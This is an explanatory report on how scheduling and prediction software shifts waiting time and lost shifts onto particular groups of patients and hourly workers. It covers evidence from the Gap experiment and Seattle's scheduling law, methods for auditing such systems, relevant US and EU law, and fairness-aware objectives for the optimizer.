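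Software can also enforce limits on managers. In October 2015 Gap told all its US stores to stop using on-call shifts and to post schedules two weeks ahead. It reprogrammed the scheduling system so that managers could not enter on-call shifts, and the practice ended at once. But the two-week rule depended on managers' cooperation. Three stores with high manager turnover mostly ignored it, and the others met it about 90% of the time.

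### What hourly workers report

Standard government surveys collect little information about work schedules, so the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett founded the Shift Project. Parents had told them in interviews how hard it was to fit childcare around changing hours and to rely on an income that varied from week to week. Since 2016 the project has surveyed workers at large companies in groceries, pharmacies, clothing, fast food and other services, according to the Shift Project's *Unpredictable and Unstable* (2026). It recruits them through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The total is more than 200,000 hourly workers, according to a notice of a talk by Schneider, the Shift Project's *Yale's Institution for Social and Policy Studies (ISPS)* (2025).

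In autumn 2021, 64% of the workers surveyed had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, and a quarter had as little as three days, according to the Shift Project (2022). Employers had recently changed the timing of a shift for 57% of workers, put 21% on call and cancelled a shift for 11%. Thirty-six percent had worked a "clopening", closing the store at night and opening it the next morning. The pandemic had changed these figures very little.

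Other surveys cover more kinds of jobs. *Addressing Income Volatility Would Help Millions of Workers*, from the US think tank CEPR, reports that employers change the hours of about two-thirds of hourly workers from month to month. The National Women's Law Center's *Collateral Damage* (2025) gives a figure of 28%, but this covers all employees and counts only those whose hours typically fluctuate by more than 25%.

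Workers with unstable schedules also report more psychological distress and worse sleep. The Shift Project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* reports distress among 64% of workers whose shifts had been cancelled and fewer than half of the others. Three-quarters of the whole sample rated their sleep as fair or poor, and those with unpredictable schedules slept worse than the rest.

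These comparisons can't show that the schedules caused the distress. The companies that cancel shifts may also pay less or treat staff worse in other ways. People in financial trouble may have to take whatever job they can get, and a manager may cut the hours of someone who is already struggling. The advertisements could also attract people with a grievance, although the researchers weight their samples to match the workforce on characteristics such as age and race.

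However, self-reports do not necessarily exaggerate how much schedules vary, and staff who answered a survey in the Gap study seem if anything to have understated it. About 70% of them agreed that they generally worked the same days each week, but company records showed exactly the same days in only about one week in four. The two measures are not equivalent, since "generally" allows for exceptions.

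### Differences by race

The Shift Project's *It's About Time* (2019) found that 17% of non-white workers in shops and restaurants had a shift cancelled in the previous month, compared with 13% of white workers. Where people work accounts for part of this gap. The Stanford Social Innovation Review, summarizing a study by Storer, Schneider and Harknett, reports that non-white workers tend to work for companies where unstable scheduling is more common.

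According to the National Women's Law Center, people of colour are more likely than white workers at the same company to have cancelled and on-call shifts, and women of colour are especially likely to have them. The gap within one company is probably smaller than the 4-point gap, because that figure covers the whole sector.

Storer, Schneider and Harknett (2020), in *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?*, found that having a manager of a different race played a significant role in racial and ethnic gaps in job quality, though some of the difference remained unexplained. This suggests that some of the harm comes from managers' discretion as well as from companies. A program that schedules only by availability would not favour a manager's friends. But it might still give fewer hours to people whose second job or bus timetable limits when they can work,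 and it would not make the exceptions that a considerate manager makes for them.

### What Gap changed in its stores

The strongest argument for unstable schedules is that they make shops more efficient. Williams and colleagues tested part of that argument at 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Managers agreed to take part before learning which group their store would join. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random and kept the three that had helped develop the programme in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 controls.

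Managers in the treatment stores tried to keep shift start and end times the same every day and to give each person the same shifts each week. They promised a core group of part-timers about 20 hours a week or more, though without a firm guarantee. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Thirteen of the stores also got money for extra staff at times when their sales data suggested they were short-handed. The stores kept the same scheduling software, and managers usually overrode some or all of its schedules.

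The schedules became only a little steadier.

| Measure | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 46% | 41% |
| Chance of shifts at the same time of day, at the programme's peak | 62% | 66% |
| Staff who had a say in which days they worked | 66% | 75% |
| Hours worked per week, at the programme's peak | 19.9 | 18.3 |

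Even so, the stores' sales rose. Williams and colleagues first reported a 7% rise in median sales, worth $2.9 million over 35 weeks. Their later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, reports that sales rose by 3.3% and hours of labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour rose by 5.1%. The later estimate is safer because it compares all the stores assigned to each group, whether or not their managers followed the programme.

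If the 7% and the $2.9 million are for the same stores and weeks, a 3.3% rise would be about $1.4 million in sales. The additional staff cost about $31,200. Even if only a tenth of the new sales were profit, the programme would have earned more than four times the cost of the additional staff. This estimate leaves out the time managers spent on training and planning.

So the instability that these stores removed had apparently not made them more efficient. Williams and colleagues suggest several reasons, all of them benefits of stable schedules that the software's formula leaves out. Staff who work regular shifts know where the stock is and which bus to catch. Experienced staff became less likely to leave, although overall turnover did not change. One manager said that writing the weekly schedule now took an hour and a half instead of three or four hours.

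The result applies to a fairly small change at one company. Every store in the study had already stopped using on-call shifts, so the experiment can't show whether such shifts save money. It also tested the practices together rather than separately. More staff on the floor might explain some of the extra sales, but total hours fell, so their timing would have to matter more than their number.

The fall in hours is less welcome for workers, because about half of the part-timers wanted more work. Some of the reduction may have been voluntary. In weeks when staff used the swapping app, they worked an average of one hour less than scheduled, presumably because colleagues did not fully cover the shifts they gave away. The core group's hours rose from 21 to 26 a week, but it had only 77 members.

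### Effects on sleep and money

Williams, Lambert and colleagues' *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019) found that the programme's clearest benefit was better sleep. It raised how staff in the treatment stores rated their sleep quality by 6% to 8%. The programme had no clear effect on food insecurity or on conflict between work and family, and the evidence on stress and financial difficulty was mixed.

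The sleep result is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested seven outcomes, and it would not stay significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Only 48% of eligible workers answered a survey. The finding is more believable because schedules plausibly affect sleep directly. Before the programme, staff slept 6.2 hours on workdays and 7.9 hours on days off.

In the same surveys, about half of the staff had recently skimped on food or worried about affording it. The share was 70% among African-American workers, 61% among Hispanic workers and 38% among white workers. Nearly half of the staff had a second job, and almost a quarter of parents said their schedule had disrupted their childcare in the past month. Cutting hours equally across a store would therefore burden some staff more than others.

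### Seattle's charge for late changes

Some cities have tried to make employers pay for unstable schedules through *fair-workweek laws*. Seattle's took effect in July 2017 and covers hourly workers at retail and food chains with at least 500 employees worldwide (full-service restaurants must also have at least 40 locations). Employers must post schedules two weeks ahead and pay extra if they change them later or if a worker closes and then opens with less than ten hours' rest in between. They must also offer additional hours to existing staff before hiring anyone new.

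The payment for late changes discourages the shop from cancelling shifts. In the earlier example, the shop saves $60 in wages by cancelling one shift, so it cancels whenever the worker would bring in less than $60. If it had to pay half the wages anyway, it would save only $30, so it would keep a worker who could bring in $40 on a quiet afternoon by serving the few customers and sorting the stock. When it did cancel, the worker would get $30 instead of nothing. That $30 would not cover the worker's full loss, so the shop would still cancel more shifts than if it bore the whole cost.

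*Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) evaluated Seattle's scheduling law by surveying 754 workers in the city before the law took effect and 441 two years afterwards. The study compared the changes in Seattle with changes among workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas without such a law.

| Outcome after two years | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
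|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 | Yes |
| Last-minute change without extra pay | −13 | Yes |
| On-call shift | −7 | No |
| Cancelled shift without pay | −3 | No |
| Good or very good sleep | +11 | Yes |
| At least one material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | −10 | Yes |

Employers responded to the price by changing schedules less and by paying for more of the changes they made. Roughly two-thirds of the fall in unpaid late changes came from fewer changes and one-third from extra pay, according to Harknett, Schneider and Irwin's report to the city, *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2021). Their *Evaluating the Impacts of the Seattle Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2020) found that the share of workers who got paid for changes had risen by about 7 percentage points in the first year. By the second year the effect was only 4 points. Employers may have learned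 to avoid the charge, though the difference could also be sampling error.

Requirements to pay extra for late schedule changes also have to be enforced. Two years after the law took effect, more than 40% of covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice, and about half reported a recent late change without extra pay. Not all of these were violations, because the survey questions could not capture every detail of the law. Oregon, where the first statewide law took effect in 2018, seems to have had similar trouble. In a set of 75 interviews, workers there reported more notice and more rest between shifts, but said employers still changed schedules at short notice without extra pay.

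### How far to trust the Seattle results

*Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a June 2026 U.S. Department of Labor review of the study with the same title, rates the study's causal evidence "low". Only Seattle had the law, so nobody can separate the law's effect from anything else that happened there at the same time. The department had helped fund the study.

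This objection is stronger for some results than for others. A law that requires two weeks' notice is the obvious explanation for a jump in notice at the same companies. The fall in hardship is harder to explain, because average weekly hours did not change. Steadier pay and easier planning might account for it, but so might something else in Seattle's economy. When Harknett and colleagues instead compared Seattle workers with those just outside the city, the effects were smaller. The researchers suggest that suburban employers had also improved schedules, but a regional trend would produce the same pattern. The sleep result has the best outside support, since the randomized Gap study also found an improvement.

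Harknett and colleagues also estimate that removing all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. This estimate deserves little weight because the law removed about half of one kind per worker, on average, and they assume the benefits would continue at a similar rate up to a change six times as large.

### Employers' objections and the effect on hours

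Employers have generally resisted these laws, arguing mainly that customers are unpredictable. PetSmart, a pet-supplies chain, told Fortune (2022) that its scheduling balances the needs of customers and staff with "the unique demands of retail during a pandemic". Gap's figures weaken this argument, since footfall explained less than a third of the variation in hours. They also suggest that a charge for late changes would work best if the department that caused them paid it. If marketing moves a promotion and the store pays the penalty, marketing has no reason to plan better.

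A more serious worry is that employers might respond to scheduling laws by offering fewer hours. In Seattle they did not, on average. But there was no sign that the rule requiring employers to offer hours first to existing staff was working, and the estimate was slightly in the wrong direction. The surveys covered only people who had jobs, so they can't show whether the law led companies to hire fewer workers. Having to pay extra for late changes could also discourage managers from offering last-minute shifts to workers who want them. An app like Gap's could help if the law did not require extra pay for swaps that workers choose themselves.

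Some large employers have changed their scheduling without being legally required to. Walmart introduced regular core schedules and shift swapping in 2018, for a workforce of more than a million. Voluntary changes are easier to undo. After the experiment ended, Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days.

### Where the laws stand in 2026

Fair-workweek laws still cover only parts of the United States. San Francisco, Seattle, New York City, Philadelphia, Chicago, Los Angeles and the state of Oregon have them. San Francisco's law took effect before Seattle's, which the city still lists among the labour standards it enforces. Bills in Congress would set similar rules nationally, but none has become law.

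Most of these laws apply to large chains in retail or food service, so an employee of a small independent café usually has no such protection. Chicago's broader law, as passed, covered workers earning up to $26 an hour or $50,000 a year in several industries, including hotels, warehouses and healthcare. A nursing assistant employed by a large Chicago hospital could therefore be entitled to advance notice of shifts and pay for late changes, which a contractor on a nursing app would probably not get.

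## How a burden shift is detected and who has to look

A burden shift rarely shows up in an organization's own reports, because those reports give totals such as overtime, occupancy and wages. To find one, somebody has to compare what happens to different groups of patients or workers. Many hospitals test their predictive software for bias, but the usual test can miss a burden shift.

### Why an accurate model can pass a bias test

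Analysts usually test whether a model predicts equally well for each group. They might compare its AUC or calibration for Black and white patients, as Agovi and colleagues did with Epic's no-show model in Texas.

The clinic in the earlier five-patient example would pass because it knew each patient's true chance of attending, even though the three patients least likely to attend did all the waiting.

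If a model has been underestimating Black patients' no-shows, as in Texas, correcting its predictions can lengthen their waits. Predictions are still worth checking because wrong ones do separate harm, but checking them doesn't show who ends up waiting.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of catching such a problem involves a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

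The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. An algorithm can have this bias even if it predicts costs accurately for both groups, so testing it against costs could easily have missed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with how sick patients were, since illness was the reason for offering help.

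Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, Black patients would get about 2.6 times as many. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

The same method works for scheduling, beds and staffing. An auditor identifies the quantity the software uses, asks what matters to the people affected, and compares that between groups.

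| System | What the software works with | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive overbooking | Chance of attending | Minutes waited by patients who came |
| Ward-bed assignment | Time since the bed request, type of bed | Hours from arrival to reaching the ward |
| Help with discharge | Predicted length of stay | Days in hospital after a patient is well enough to leave |
| Nurse staffing | Hours of care implied by the records | Necessary care left undone |
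| Shop rosters | Hours needed according to the sales forecast | Shifts cancelled and pay lost |

Most items in the last column are harder to collect than those in the middle column. For example, few hospitals will have a running count of care that nurses had no time to give, so someone would have to survey the nurses or observe the wards.

### Simulating the plan before launch

A clinic can look for unequal waits before any patient experiences them. It takes last year's appointments, gives each patient the score the model would have produced at booking, and has the optimizer rebuild every day's schedule. It then replays each day with the patients who actually came and adds up each group's waiting time. Samorani and colleagues found their 30% gap in a similar way.

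The clinic needs records of attendance, arrival times and visit lengths. It also needs to know each patient's race, insurance or other group, even if the model never uses that information.

A simulation lets the clinic try other settings easily. In the five-patient example, if the shared slot moved to the end of the session, C would never wait, and D and E would wait as long as before. Expected overtime would rise from 6.5 minutes to 10.8. A manager can then decide whether sparing C the wait is worth about four more minutes of the doctor's time.

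The replay assumes patients would have behaved the same way under the new schedule. Someone who came at 4 p.m. last year might have missed a 10 a.m. appointment. A doctor who is running late may also hurry, which shortens the simulated wait but worsens the visit. If a supplier won't let the clinic run the software on old data, the clinic can at least use the scores to work out which patients would have shared a slot.

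### Measuring waits and lost hours afterwards

Once the system is running, the clinic can measure waits directly from the scheduled time, the check-in time and the time the doctor began seeing the patient. It should also count patients who gave up and left. A shop needs the roster as first posted, a dated record of every change, and the hours it finally paid for. If the software overwrites the old roster, the shop has no record of cancelled shifts.

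Averages can make the burden look milder than it is. D's average wait is 9 minutes, but D has no wait on 70% of visits and waits half an hour on the other 30%. Comparing how often each group waits more than 20 or 30 minutes would show these long waits.

Statistical adjustment can hide the burden shift an auditor is looking for. An optimizer that uses only no-show scores treats patients with the same score alike, whatever their race. Any racial gap it creates comes from differences in those scores, so the gap disappears when an analyst compares only patients with equal scores. The unadjusted gap is therefore the right measure of who bears the burden, and adjusted figures can then help explain why.

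Small clinics also have trouble getting enough data. Suppose Black patients wait 3 minutes longer than others, individual waits have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and 30% of patients are Black. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic needs:

visits = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ (3² × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 1,660

| Gap in average wait | Smaller group's share of patients | Visits needed | Days needed at 40 visits a day |
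|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 30% | 1,660 | 42 |
| 3 minutes | 5% | 7,340 | 183 |
| 1 minute | 30% | 14,900 | 373 |
| 1 minute | 5% | 66,000 | 1,650 |

Real audits need more visits than this because a doctor who runs late delays everyone that day, so the waits are not independent. Hospital stays vary even more. Even with 22,291 admissions, Prucnal and colleagues had a margin of error of about 36 minutes either way on the difference in boarding time between Black and white patients. A clinic that finds no significant gap after a month has therefore learned very little and should report the margin of error with the result. Pooling data from several clinics helps if they use the software the same way.

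### Comparing clinics with and without the system

A gap measured after launch may have existed before it. Suppose that before a clinic starts using predictions to overbook appointments, Black patients wait 14 minutes and other patients wait 12. Afterwards, they wait 18 and 13 minutes. The gap has grown from 2 minutes to 5, so only 3 of those minutes are new. Nobody could tell this without the earlier figures, so someone must plan the audit before the launch.

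Even those 3 minutes may have another cause, such as a doctor leaving. Comparing the clinic with one that did not adopt the system, as Harknett and colleagues compared Seattle with other cities, helps rule this out. Randomly choosing which clinics start first, or which weeks the software is on, is better still.

These comparisons need much more data, because each additional average adds sampling error. Detecting a 3-minute *change* in the gap takes about four times as many visits as detecting a 3-minute gap, or roughly 6,600 split equally between the periods before and after. Adding a comparison clinic of the same size quadruples that to about 26,500. A single clinic could rarely collect this much data, but a large health system could. NHS England had a good opportunity when it announced that ten more trusts would get Deep Medical's software, since it could have staggered the start dates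 at random and published waiting times by deprivation.

### Counting who was flagged and what followed

A quicker check is to count the patients the model flags in each group and record what staff then do. At the University of Chicago, people caught the problem with the length-of-stay model by asking who would get the case managers.

Comparing flag rates takes less data than comparing waiting times because a flag is either yes or no. If a model flags 30% of Black patients and 20% of others, and 30% of the clinic's patients are Black, about 730 appointments are enough to detect the difference. That is less than half the number needed to detect a 3-minute gap in waiting. The clinic doesn't need to time anything, and it can count the flags before it acts on any score.

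A count of flagged patients is hard to interpret without a record of what happened next, since a flag may lead to a phone call or to a shared slot. Where staff make the final choice, as at St. Thomas, the log has to include their actions as well as the software's suggestions, since they may overbook some flagged patients and spare others. Counting the flagged patients who came on time is also useful, because they bear a burden meant to offset other people's absences.

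### When race and income are missing

All of these checks require knowing which group each person belongs to. Medical records are often missing race and ethnicity data and rarely include income. They may be least complete for some of the people it is most important to include in an audit. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care*, a 2024 survey study, cites earlier work in which patients who had experienced discrimination in healthcare were more likely to withhold information from their providers.

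Researchers often use a patient's postcode in place of income, as Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues did in Toronto. This makes real gaps look smaller. Suppose poor patients wait 5 minutes longer than others, and that they make up 40% of patients from poor postcodes and 10% of those from elsewhere. The average wait then differs between the two groups of postcodes by only 5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 1.5 minutes. An auditor would see less than a third of the true gap and need about 11 times as many visits to detect it. In the United States, insurance status is usually a better guide to income, because clinics have to record who is on Medicaid to get paid.

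In December 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Those reports counted employees by type of job, so they could not have shown who lost shifts. But the requirement gave companies one reason to collect the information. Without it, a company may stop, and then nobody could match the information to the rosters.

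### How many hospitals check

In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had done so for all or most of them. Another 21% didn't know whether they had. More hospitals (82%) had checked accuracy.

In 2023, only 44% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) appears to rely on this figure when it reports that fewer than half of hospitals tested for bias. Including hospitals that tested only a few models, the share was 73%. Since then, hospitals have therefore tested more of their models, while the share of hospitals doing any testing has barely grown.

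These percentages don't measure waits or workloads. A hospital that compared its no-show model's AUCs by race could truthfully report that it evaluates the model for bias, even if it never checked which patients share appointment slots. About three quarters of the hospitals also named more than one body as accountable for evaluating their models, most often a special committee or department heads. A committee that reviews models may never see the clinic's waiting times, and the manager who does see them may not know that a model affects them.

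McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Paige Nong, who led the study, warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models that developers may have designed for very different patients. So some of the hospitals least able to check their models are probably among those with the largest numbers of poor patients.

### What patients think of these predictions

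Patients are less comfortable with administrative predictions than with clinical ones. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* reports how many of 1,488 US adults surveyed in late 2021 were "fairly" or "very" comfortable with each use.

| What the model predicts | Share comfortable |
|---|---|
| Stroke in an emergency | 55.8% |
| Colon cancer | 52.3% |
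| Sepsis | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for a kidney transplant | 46.5% |
| Missed appointments | 36.6% |
| Payment of bills | 21.6% |

People who had experienced discrimination in healthcare had about half the odds of being comfortable with both administrative uses. If 20% of other patients were comfortable with both, about 11% of this group would be. They were also less comfortable with the transplant model, but not with the other three clinical models. One possible reason is that the transplant model, like a no-show model used for overbooking, can put a patient at the back of a queue.

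The survey asked about the prediction, not what a clinic does with it. Some respondents might feel differently about a no-show score if the clinic used it to offer them a ride. Still, the results don't support the idea that scheduling software needs less scrutiny because it is merely administrative.

### What US law requires for patients

Federal regulators scrutinize clinical software much more closely than software for managing healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration oversees some clinical models as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act excludes management models from this oversight unless the agency thinks they could have serious consequences for health.

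The most relevant law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They had until May 1, 2025 to comply.

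This duty applies only to tools that support clinical decisions. In the preamble to the rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) excludes patient scheduling and staffing when they are "unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care". The duty therefore seems not to cover ordinary overbooking for no-shows or most staffing software. It does cover rules for rationing intensive care, and HHS gives a triage flowchart as an example. Software that assigns ward beds is harder to classify, because choosing who gets a monitored bed is partly a medical judgement.

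Even for clinical tools, hospitals don't have to search for proxies, because HHS decided there were too many possible proxies. Even if the duty extended to scheduling, a no-show model that used attendance history and postcodes but not race or age could fall outside it. HHS also declined to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, so a patient who keeps getting a shared slot may have no way to find out why.

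A tool outside this rule can still break the law. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination covers all of a hospital's operations, under the definitions in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation. National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that non-clinical tools may discriminate unlawfully. But the hospital has no specific duty to look for discrimination in such a tool. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

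In most of the earlier cases, nobody set out to harm a particular group. Lawyers call this kind of harm *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without a good enough reason. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law against it. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS did the same in July 2026, but it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

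Patients can't easily take over enforcement themselves. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, points out that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, but Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far a disparate-impact claim could succeed under Section 1557. HHS also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately, which probably makes an objective that takes race into account legally riskier.

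Section 1557 doesn't prohibit discrimination based on income or Medicaid coverage. Even if the bed algorithm at Massachusetts General caused all the extra boarding time for Medicaid patients, that alone would not violate the law. A patient would have to show that the delay amounted to discrimination based on race, disability or another protected characteristic.

### What US law requires for workers

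Workers have stronger formal legal protection. The text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, prohibits unjustified disparate impact, so an agency cannot remove the ban by rewriting a regulation. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's longstanding interpretation. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises employers that the opinion does not bind the courts and that workers can still sue. It also quotes former EEOC leaders, who call disparate-impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated decisions.

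The EEOC has mostly withdrawn from such cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency told its field offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by September 30, 2025, and that it eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists. The agency also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines on judging whether a hiring test or similar procedure has an unjustified unequal effect. National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for that decision.

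A worker who sues without the agency's help has to get the rosters, match them to workers' race or sex, and pay someone to analyse them. That is a lot of work over two lost shifts. Fair-workweek laws avoid this problem because an employer owes the same payment for a late schedule change whoever the worker is.

Employers still have a legal reason to look at their data. National Law Review observes that statistics once used to support a disparate-impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that found a gap and did nothing might therefore look worse in court than one that never checked. This could encourage some employers to fix the gaps they find and discourage others from looking.

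### State laws and the EU AI Act

Some states have gone further than the federal government, mainly on employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, discipline, dismissal or the conditions of employment. A court could well treat a worker's schedule as one of those conditions. Illinois also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules on automated decisions at work took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, which would help anyone trying to work out who lost hours. New York City requires yearly bias audits, but only of software for hiring and promotion.

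Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that also covered important decisions about healthcare, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Such a law would apply to appointment software only if giving a patient a worse slot counts as an important decision about care, and it might not if the result is a half-hour wait.

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of systems on its high-risk list to manage risks, check their data for bias and keep logs. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that ranked patients for intensive care in a crisis would probably qualify. It doesn't mention outpatient scheduling or ward beds. For employment, the list covers software that allocates tasks according to a person's behaviour or characteristics. An app that offers the best shifts to workers with high reliability scores seems to fit, but a program that only matches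 stated availability to a sales forecast may not. The same entry covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, and a court could read that wording more broadly.

As passed in 2024, the Act set these requirements to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards companies would follow.

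## How the objective can be written to prevent it

A clinic that finds an unequal burden can change the data its model uses or the formula its optimizer minimizes. The standard formula doesn't account for which patients wait, but it can be changed in several ways to do so.

### Penalties, caps, guarantees and worst-off objectives

In the table, the *gap* is the difference between two groups' average waits, counting only patients who come.

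| Change | Formula |
|---|---|
| Penalize the gap | minimize: schedule cost + λ × gap |
| Cap the gap | minimize: schedule cost, subject to: gap ≤ δ |
| Guarantee a maximum wait | minimize: schedule cost, subject to: every patient's wait ≤ W |
| Protect the worst-off group | minimize: a × n × (longest group average) + b × idle time + c × overtime |

With a penalty, someone has to decide how heavily to weight each minute of the gap, and this weight, λ, is as hard to interpret as the one Chen and Hooker warned about. A cap needs only a limit, δ, but a strict limit may leave only expensive schedules.

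In the last formula, n is the number of patients expected to come. If both groups wait equally long, n times the average wait is the total wait, so the formula gives the ordinary schedule cost. Otherwise, it counts every patient as if they had waited as long as the worst-off group. The race-aware objective works roughly this way, and the race-unaware one uses individuals instead of groups.

Caps can apply to measures other than minutes. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier models that use such caps. One limits how much average waits differ between times of day. The other groups patients by the part of the body being scanned and limits how far each group's rejection rate for MRI scans can depart from the average.

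Shanklin and colleagues suggest quotas for desirable slots. If 30% of patients are Black, the optimizer might have to give them at least 20% of these slots and give other patients at least 60%. These quotas still allow a large difference. On a day with 100 patients and 40 desirable slots, a schedule would meet both quotas if 8 of the 30 Black patients (27%) and 32 of the 70 others (46%) got one. A version that doesn't use race reserves 20% of the desirable slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show risk.

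### What worked on the overbooking data

Samorani and colleagues tried four changes on the specialty clinic's data. Shanklin and colleagues report how much each change reduced the gap and how much it lowered schedule quality (the opposite of schedule cost).

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | 0% | 14% |
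| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not significant | 1% |

Without individual predictions, the software assigns every patient the clinic's average chance of attending. This removes the basis for giving one patient a worse slot than another, but the software also can't identify which two patients are unlikely to both turn up.

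Removing socio-economic inputs such as zip code, marital status and employment keeps some of that information. The gap shrinks but doesn't close, because the model still uses each patient's attendance history. The predictions also get worse for everyone, including patients whose slots had nothing to do with the gap. (At UCSF, dropping sensitive inputs made almost no difference to accuracy, so the loss probably varies between clinics.)

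A new objective can use the same predictions to even out expected waits. To do this, the software must estimate who is likely to wait, which depends on who is likely to come. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend changing the optimizer when predictions are accurate and the model when they are not. With a score as weak as the one JPS tested in Texas, the first step would be to change the model.

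However, the advantage comes mainly from the race-aware objective, which uses each patient's race and gave the best result. The race-unaware objective cost as much as removing inputs and left a gap only 2 percentage points smaller, which is too little to mean much at a single clinic.

The researchers have described the race-unaware results in different ways. The original study's abstract says these methods "fail to obtain both efficiency and fairness", while Shanklin and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, write that the race-unaware objective largely avoids the trade-off. Cutting a 30% gap to 8% with a 4% loss seems a decent result for a clinic that can't or won't use race. Samorani also told Anderson (2023) that the race-aware approach involved "no decrease in efficiency", although there was a 1% loss.

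All these figures come from computed schedules for one clinic's patients, so the 1% might not hold elsewhere.

### What fairness costs in the five-patient clinic

Making the schedule fair raises the objective much more in the earlier five-patient example. When overtime counts four times as much as waiting, the lowest possible objective value is 43.2. In the schedule that achieves it, only C, D and E wait, and they are each 60% likely to come, compared with 90% for A and B.

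To give both groups the same average wait, the clinic can book A, C and E in the first three slots and put B and D together in the last. The probability that B and D both come is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so expected waiting is 0.54 × 30 = 16.2 minutes. Expected overtime is also 16.2 minutes, and the cost is 16.2 + 4 × 16.2 = 81.

When B comes, D is there 60% of the time, and B waits in half of those cases, so B's average wait is 9 minutes. D waits longer, 13.5 minutes on average, because B shows up more reliably. Nobody else waits, so the average wait is 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 minutes across A and B, and 13.5 ÷ 3 = 4.5 minutes across C, D and E.

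There are only 28 ways to arrange two reliable and three unreliable patients around one shared slot, so all of them can be checked. The table shows the lowest-cost arrangement under each rule. To meet the 15-minute limit, the clinic also has to move some appointment times.

| Rule | Schedule | Average wait, A and B | Average wait, C, D and E | Overtime | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | A, B, D+E, C | 0 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 43.2 |
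| Gap of at most 1 minute | D+E, A, C, B | 8.3 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 52.6 |
| No group average over 6 minutes | A, B, C, D+E | 0 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |
| No wait over 15 minutes | A, B, D, then E at 10:15 and C at 10:45 | 0 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 57.6 |
| Equal averages | A, C, E, B+D | 4.5 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 81.0 |

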